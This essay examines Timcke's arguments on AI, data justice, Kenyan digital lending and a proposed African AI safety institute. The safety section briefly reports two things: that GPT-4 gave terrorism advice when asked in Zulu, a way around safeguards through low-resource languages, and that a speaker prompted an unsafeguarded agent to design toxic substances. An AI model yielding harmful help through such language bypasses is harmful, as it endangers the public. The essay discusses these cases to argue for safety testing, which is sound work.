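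The emphasis on the press follows from Timcke's view that journalists cover AI as a story about technology when they should ask who controls it. He wants them to find out whether African data goes into AI products and whether any of the money comes back. Schroeder presented the brief at the M20 summit in September 2025. Research ICT Africa's *Shifting AI from tech talk to power politics* reports that she also called for digital taxes and for platforms to share revenue with the media.

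These measures are modest compared with the problem the brief describes. An impact assessment might stop a government from buying a faulty welfare system, but it would not raise an image labeller's pay. It also would not cover a private lending app, because the proposal is about AI in government. Reporters could investigate the app, which is perhaps the best argument for funding them.

The M20 handed its declaration to the G20 the following month. Press Portal's *M20 Summit Culminates In Johannesburg Declaration Handed To G20 Championing Media Independence* (2025) points to some common ground with G20 texts, such as a statement by the chair of the AI task force that AI systems should respect local ownership and copyright. But similar wording does not show that the brief influenced anyone. The ministers also committed to open data as a public good, which is in tension with Howson and Gillwald's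 warning that open data can let established companies freely take a community's records.

A more basic problem arises in countries where the government does not tolerate criticism. An official assessment is worth little if nobody may dispute it, and a newspaper can't act as a watchdog if its editor is in jail. *The politics of data justice* (2025), an article in the journal *Information, Communication & Society*, makes a broader form of this objection, arguing that data justice scholars have relied on participation as the remedy but have barely discussed what it means under authoritarian rule.

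RIA is open to this criticism. Howson and Gillwald criticise European-style data rules for assuming democratic government, yet they propose to involve affected communities through "representative democratic institutions". RIA concedes in its submission that public participation was inadequate when African states adopted the AU Data Policy Framework, which RIA helped to draft. The M20 brief at least includes penalties for repressive governments, though the G20 would have to persuade its own members to impose them. Where participation is a formality, it may be safer to collect less data, and foreign donors and companies could help by declining to build the database.

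### Digital lending

Mobile lending is a hard case for the whole argument because it gives excluded people something they want. Timcke's main example is M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that lets people send money and borrow by phone. The telecoms company Safaricom launched it in 2007 with British aid money, and by 2018 the service had 30 million customers.

A bank usually judges an applicant by her payslips and past loans. Many Kenyans have neither, so lenders use phone records instead. A study on the website of Fabio De Masi, a German politician who has presented his work to Timcke's team at RIA, describes how lenders can estimate a person's income and risk of default from how often they buy airtime. It quotes the economist Co-Pierre Georg as saying that even a phone's brand offers clues.

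The lender compares these signals with the records of past borrowers. If 5% of those who bought airtime regularly failed to repay, against 20% of those who bought it irregularly, a new applicant with irregular purchases counts as a 20% risk, however careful she is with money. Assuming defaulters repay nothing and the lender has no other costs, it breaks even on $100 loans by collecting about $105 from each regular buyer who repays and $125 from each irregular one. A woman whom a bank would have refused can now borrow, but her $25 charge is about five times what someone with a steadier income pays. The higher charge also makes her more likely to default.

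Inclusion can therefore do harm even when the score is accurate. Timcke, following the scholars Kevin Donovan and Emma Park, describes Kenyan workers who use their wages to repay one loan and then borrow against future wages to cover the next. He says fintech, or digital finance, is creating a "digital-creditor-debtor-divide" in Africa. He does not define the term, but he seems to mean a split between the owners of lending platforms and the people permanently in debt to them. Getting more people online does not close this divide and may widen it by adding more debtors.

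Timcke made that claim without qualification in 2021. But in *FinTech and Neocolonialism in Africa*, the Center for Advanced Internet Studies' outline of his 2022 fellowship, he proposed to investigate whether such a divide "may arise" and called financial inclusion "vital". This more cautious position fits the evidence better.

Some of that evidence supports him. The study on Fabio De Masi's website found that phone banking had given unbanked Kenyans access to finance, but also that M-Pesa charged poor people exorbitant fees and that the money went more into consumer debt than productive investment. Greta Bull, who then led the financial-inclusion body CGAP, told its annual meeting that household debt in Zambia had almost quadrupled in the 33 months to September 2018, and that digital credit seemed to be behind much of the growth in lending. But Zambia started from a low base, with private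 credit at 11% of GDP in 2017, half the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

A rise in debt could mean that families are in financial trouble, or that they can finally borrow to cover a hospital bill. Accounts of individual borrowers show how a debt trap works, but not how common it is. Researchers can measure what difference a loan made by comparing people whose credit scores were just above the cutoff with people just below it, because the two groups are very similar before the loan. Timcke cites no such comparison in the essay, so he has shown that digital credit can trap people, but not that borrowers are worse off overall.

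Some of the harms are easier to deal with. *Late payment means public shame*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes a report that the lending app OKash obtained access to users' contacts through its terms and conditions. The title refers to what can happen when a borrower falls behind. A privacy law can forbid this, especially since the borrower's relatives never agreed to anything, but it would not change the price of the loan or who owns the lender.

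Timcke blames ownership, and some of the facts support him. Tala and Branch, two of Kenya's best-known lending apps, had their headquarters in California, according to ThisDay's *Perpetual Debt in the Silicon Savannah* (2019). Safaricom fits a theory of foreign control less well, because the Kenyan government owned 35% of it when Timcke wrote. He replies that neocolonialism has always worked through local partners. He adds that the government was earning money from its citizens' debts while paying for some of the social damage, which gave it mixed motives for regulating lenders. That conflict of interest is real, but if foreign and local ownership both count as signs of neocolonialism, it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

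Roitman, in *Platform economies*, objects more generally that scholars make different assumptions about digital platforms depending on where the platforms operate. This objection applies less to Timcke than to most scholars, because he had already made a similar case about American technology companies. He has also become more careful about the colonial comparison. In *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (Africa Is a Country, 2026), he and Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh grant that it can understate Africans' agency.

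Globeistan's *When digital lending feels like financial colonialism* includes a proposal for online lending cooperatives with open-source credit scoring, which would address the problem of ownership, if that is the problem, by making borrowers the shareholders. Africans have plenty of experience with saving together, and Timcke cites an estimate that South Africa's informal savings networks hold $3 billion. A cooperative could return its surplus to its members and agree to charge them all the same rate. But it would still have to cover its losses, so members who repay reliably would be paying for those who do not.

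## AI safety, justice and who decides

On AI safety, as on lending apps, Timcke asks who controls the technology and who benefits from it. People who work on AI safety try to prevent AI systems from causing harm through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. Those who work on alignment, one branch of the field, try to make a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Timcke has difficulty with the word "people", because a company's shareholders and the workers who label its data may intend different things.

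### Whose interests AI is aligned with

In April 2023, Timcke published the essay *The valley is getting wider and deeper*. According to the summary on Africa Is a Country, it is about whether people will choose to have AI serve human rights or the owners of property.

That January, Timcke (2023) had explained in *Generative Language Models and Social Progress* why he expected private property to prevail. Usually only rich countries and large companies can afford to build language models, and the models are trained on texts that carry the past assumptions of powerful people. He blamed private property for most of today's inequality, so he did not think more inclusive data would fix it. He also described the workers in Kenya who labelled accounts of murder and child abuse so that ChatGPT could filter out such material. Even the senior workers earned at most $2 an hour. The work made the chatbot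 safer for users but often harmed the workers' own health.

Timcke's description of language models as little more than "sequence predictors" is out of date. Companies now also train their models to follow rules they have written, so a few firms deliberately choose their models' values. This makes his question about who decides more pressing.

An alignment researcher could reply that somebody has to be able to control a system before it matters whose orders it follows, since an AI that nobody can steer serves neither human rights nor shareholders. This is a good reason to work on control, but it doesn't justify postponing Timcke's question, because the companies working on control are choosing the values at the same time.

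### "Safety for some"

On 9 September 2025 Timcke spoke at a webinar on AI safety in Africa. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* quotes him as saying that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some". He asked for five things:

1. an African AI safety institute that works across borders
2. a transparency framework covering both the technology and the decisions people make with it
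3. more national capacity and "knowledge sovereignty", through AI built on varied linguistic, cultural and political data
4. economic rules that take account of lost jobs and dependence on other people's data
5. coordination across the continent.

He also compared AI safety to peacekeeping, because governments, security agencies and many others would have to act together. He doubted that technical fixes such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, would be enough. The comparison is slightly awkward because peacekeepers usually arrive after the fighting has started, and another speaker, Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, had argued that it would be reckless to wait.

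Timcke's remark is truer of some risks than others. A medical chatbot can be safe for English speakers while giving Wolof speakers dangerous advice. Preventing the release of an engineered virus, however, protects people in Dakar and Boston alike. Akogo's example was closer to the second kind of risk. He had prompted an AI agent that had no safeguards to design toxic substances, and he warned that someone could release such a substance unnoticed. A design on a computer is still a long way from a working weapon, but preventing an attack like that would be worthwhile even if injustice remained.

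Some cases raise concerns about both safety and justice. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, point out that users can get around a model's safeguards more easily in languages with little training data. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu. GPT-4 is an old model, so this is weak evidence of how current models behave. But anyone with a translation tool could have exploited the weakness, so neglecting Zulu also put people who don't speak it at risk. Timcke could make more of this point, because it gives rich countries a selfish reason to care about African languages.

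### The case for an African institute

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI systems, studies their risks and advises governments. Timcke argued in *Towards Tech Self-Determination* (December 2024) that Africa needs one. Almost all of the continent's digital technology comes from abroad, and foreign technical standards come with it. He calls these standards "a kind of shadow regulation" because they limit how much control Africans have over the systems they use.

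The institute he describes would study how models work, look for uses that address African problems, assess AI's effects on society and help governments harmonise their policies. It would also examine supply chains and watch for military and propaganda uses. Its subjects would include racial bias, the creative industries and social division.

He asks for three kinds of transparency. For a lending app, *technological transparency* would mean disclosing which phone records the app collects and how it turns them into a score. *Objective transparency* would mean disclosing what the developers want the score to achieve, such as fewer defaults or more profit per customer. *Decision-level transparency* would mean explaining to an applicant why the app turned her down. Objective transparency matters most for Timcke's purposes, because an app can score people accurately and explain every refusal even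 if its owners design it to keep customers borrowing. Decision-level transparency is the hardest to get from a large language model, because the explanation it generates for an answer may not describe how it produced that answer.

Timcke admits that African institutions struggle to investigate the most advanced models before release, but calls this an opportunity for approaches that rely on local knowledge. He is partly right, because once a model is on sale, a few Hausa speakers with ordinary accounts can learn a lot about how it behaves in Hausa. But local knowledge can't replace access to an unreleased model.

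He also warns that the institute could become a "legitimation tool" for companies. He proposes that it study economic power as well as technology, which seems like weak protection. Orembo (2026) notes in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that existing institutes rely on voluntary arrangements with companies for access to their models. An institute could publish excellent work on monopolies and still fear losing that access. Rules on who may fund it, and a right to publish bad results without a company's consent, would probably offer stronger protection.

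### The African Agenda paper

The fullest version of the proposal has 25 authors, of whom Timcke is the fourth. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, divide the risks into three categories:

- **Malicious use** is deliberate harm, such as an attempt to sway Ghana's presidential election with comments and articles from ChatGPT.
- **Malfunction** is harm from technical failure, such as diagnostic software that stops working whenever the power does.
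- **Systemic risks** come from AI's wider effects on society, such as the loss of call-centre jobs or the growth of electronic waste.

The categories come from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that is a standard reference in the field. Borrowing them was shrewd because it makes African concerns harder to dismiss as a separate subject. But some of the examples have little to do with AI. They include the Nigerian government's request for access to Twitter's systems so it could delete posts, and alleged Chinese spying through cameras at the African Union's headquarters, which China denies.

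Segun and colleagues also report that only 26.8% of the states measured, or 11 of the 41 African countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI, showed "any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability". The index's researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, before both South Africa's policy framework and the AU's Continental AI Strategy, so the figure is out of date. It probably overstated government activity even when it was new, because a country counted if the researchers found evidence in any one of three areas: government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state actors. A charity's project could put a country on the list even if its government had done nothing. Only Kenya had evidence in all three areas, and part of that evidence was a plan that called for a further plan.

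The authors propose a five-part programme:

1. AI policy based on human rights, especially those of the people most exposed to harm
2. an African AI safety institute
3. public education about AI
4. an early warning system for AI-generated disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages
5. an annual AU forum on AI safety and security.

The institute's job is narrower here than in Timcke's 2024 version. It would test AI models developed in Africa, research the region's risks and work on policy. The authors also want it to evaluate the most advanced foreign models, which matters more if nearly all the technology is imported. They say it would need to secure advanced computing power to do this, and Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

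### What exists so far

On 28 September 2025, less than three weeks after the webinar, the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025) reports that the hub will spend three years on research, training and influencing policy. Jonathan Shock, who introduced the hub and co-wrote the Agenda paper, said existential risks were important but had drawn attention away from election disinformation, surveillance and jobs. The hub shares much of Timcke's agenda, but it is a university project and lacks the authority of a continental body. It also has foreign support. A representative of Canada's International Development Research Centre, long a funder of RIA, described it as one of 13 labs in the AI for Development programme, and a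 British official spoke at the launch.

Kenya has joined the international network of AI safety institutes, and its communications regulator has set up a sandbox where it can supervise new AI applications. Orembo, who works at RIA and helps draft Kenya's AI policy, calls these encouraging first steps but says Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported models. In July 2026 she was still proposing a regional institute under the African Union.

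### Eight ways of picturing Africa

That same month, Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Timcke published an essay in Africa Is a Country describing eight "frames" in the stories people tell about AI in Africa.

| Frame | How it pictures Africa | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| African renaissance 2.0 | Able to leap over traditional industrialisation | Debt, dependence and unequal ownership |
| Vulnerability | Exposed to surveillance, bias and exclusion | Africans who contest and shape technology |
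| Anti-colonial | Already part of the AI economy, on bad terms | Differences within Africa and room to negotiate |
| Sovereignty | States that should govern their own systems | States' lack of practical control |
| Ubuntu | A source of ethics based on community | Who holds capital and sets standards |
| Linguistic justice | Speakers whom AI serves badly | Who owns the AI that does speak their language |
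| Market pragmatist | A market to open up for investors | Labour, ownership and accountability |
| Frugal innovator | Inventive with cheap, offline tools | The need for public investment |

Nyamnjoh and Timcke focus on what each frame leads people to notice, because institutions address the problems that people have noticed. They don't try to decide which frame is true. They illustrate the frames but don't count how often anyone uses them, so the essay can't show which ones are prevailing.

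The anti-colonial frame is closest to Timcke's earlier work on extraction. It challenges the view that Africa's main problem is a late start, because Africans already supply the industry with data, minerals and labour. But the authors concede that the frame can obscure differences among Africans, so that a minister and an image labeller appear to be equal victims. It can also imply that all the power lies abroad, and become too sweeping to account for the bargains African governments and companies make.

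The sovereignty frame is about authority over infrastructure, public purchasing and rules. Digital sovereignty means a polity's authority and ability to govern the digital systems it depends on. Nyamnjoh and Timcke warn that a government can claim the authority without having the ability, for instance if it relies on foreign cloud services and consultants. They also think people who use this frame are too quick to assume that the state will liberate its citizens.

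### Do these weaknesses count against the institute?

Timcke's 2024 proposal uses both frames, presenting the institute as a "bulwark" against digital colonialism and as an assertion of self-determination. His later criticisms therefore apply to the proposal too.

The criticism about placing all the power abroad has only limited force. The 2024 text is mostly about foreign companies, and an institute with the same outlook could miss harm that Africans do to one another. The Agenda paper by Segun and colleagues largely avoids this mistake. It discusses facial recognition in Zimbabwe and Uganda, where activists fear their own governments will misuse it.

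The gap between authority and practical control is a bigger problem. In *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, Jani (2026) draws on research in Kenya to argue that policies meant to increase independence can deepen dependence. (The byline reads Jani, but the biography names the author as Bulelani Jili, of Georgetown University.) He calls Kenya's reliance on training in AI and cybersecurity a "skills fix", because the programmes bring global technology firms into public institutions and prepare workers mainly for less profitable work in the industry. His account shows more clearly that dependence can survive such policies than that they deepen it, which would require a comparison with what Kenya would have been like without them. Still, an African institute could easily repeat the pattern if the companies it is supposed to test also train its staff and provide the cloud services for its evaluations.

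Even a dependent institute could help countries act more independently, because good test results make it easier to turn down a bad product. A health ministry that knows a chatbot fails in Luo can refuse to buy it, or demand a repair, without owning any of the technology. Segun and colleagues also want the AU forum to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all its members, which would give small countries more leverage than they have alone.

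The most serious weakness is the assumption that the state is on its citizens' side. Segun and colleagues want an early warning system that detects deepfakes and "incendiary narratives" in real time on social media, messaging services and radio, including in under-monitored languages such as Oromo, so that the authorities can act quickly. But they say in the same paper that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition. A government could use the system to find critics in languages that its security services can't currently monitor. Keeping the system out of private messages, and warning journalists and peacebuilders before the police, would reduce this danger but not remove it. An institute answerable to the AU would find it awkward to object, because the governments it criticised would be AU members.

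### How much one institute can do

Orembo distinguishes two kinds of risk to help decide what the institute should work on. *Model risks* come from what an AI system is capable of, such as deceiving people or helping to make a biological weapon. *Deployment risks* arise when institutions use a system on people who may be unable to refuse it or appeal against it. A model that passes every safety test in a laboratory can still do harm in a welfare office. She considers both legitimate concerns, but argues that safety institutes concentrate on model risks while many of the harms in Africa come from deployment.

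Kenya's public health insurance is an example of deployment risk. JSK Journalism Fellowships' *wizards of nothing* describes a joint investigation by Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and *The Guardian*, which found that the overhauled system, with its AI-powered algorithm, overcharged the poorest Kenyans and undercharged some of the richest. Testing chatbots for dangerous abilities would not have caught this, because it took people who could compare the charges with what families could afford.

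The distinction is less clear for languages. Orembo counts translation failures as deployment risks, and cites a UN scientific panel's report of machines that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". But that fault is in the model, and a tester could find it before any clinic used the software. The International AI Safety Report already covers bias and labour markets, so the field's definition of safety does not exclude the harms she has in mind, and the gap is mostly in what institutes test.

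Her distinction also exposes a problem with Timcke's broad mandate. Testing a model takes engineers, language experts and access to the model. Investigating an insurance system takes the legal power to see government records, and curbing economic power takes a competition authority or a tax office. A young institute that tried to cover all of this, along with culture and the creative industries, would probably do most of it badly. It could instead study AI's effects on jobs and leave the remedies to bodies that already have the power to act.

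Breadth could also crowd out work on catastrophic misuse. Wiaterek and colleagues say that African leaders already seem to pay more attention to bias than to other AI risks, and call for more preparation for terrorism, attacks on infrastructure and human extinction. They propose that the Africa AI Council, which the 40-country Smart Africa alliance initiated, convene a working group at once and then set up a permanent task force. The task force would check that models in use meet safety standards, and would later help countries build units of their own. This would be quicker than founding an institute, and the purpose is clearer. But the Council's main aim is to develop an African AI industry, so the task force would answer to a body that promotes the models being checked.

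Wiaterek and Abungu, writing for Brookings, agree with Timcke and Orembo that Africa should pool its expertise. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wiaterek and Abungu co-wrote the Agenda paper with Timcke, and Orembo is Timcke's colleague at RIA. The case for pooling is still good, since few African countries could afford their own testing team.

One argument for Timcke's priorities is that institutes in richer countries already test whether new models help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. An African institute could add far more by running those tests in Zulu or Amharic, where safeguards may be weaker, than by repeating them in English with less money and later access. The Zulu and Amharic speakers running the tests could also check the models' medical advice.
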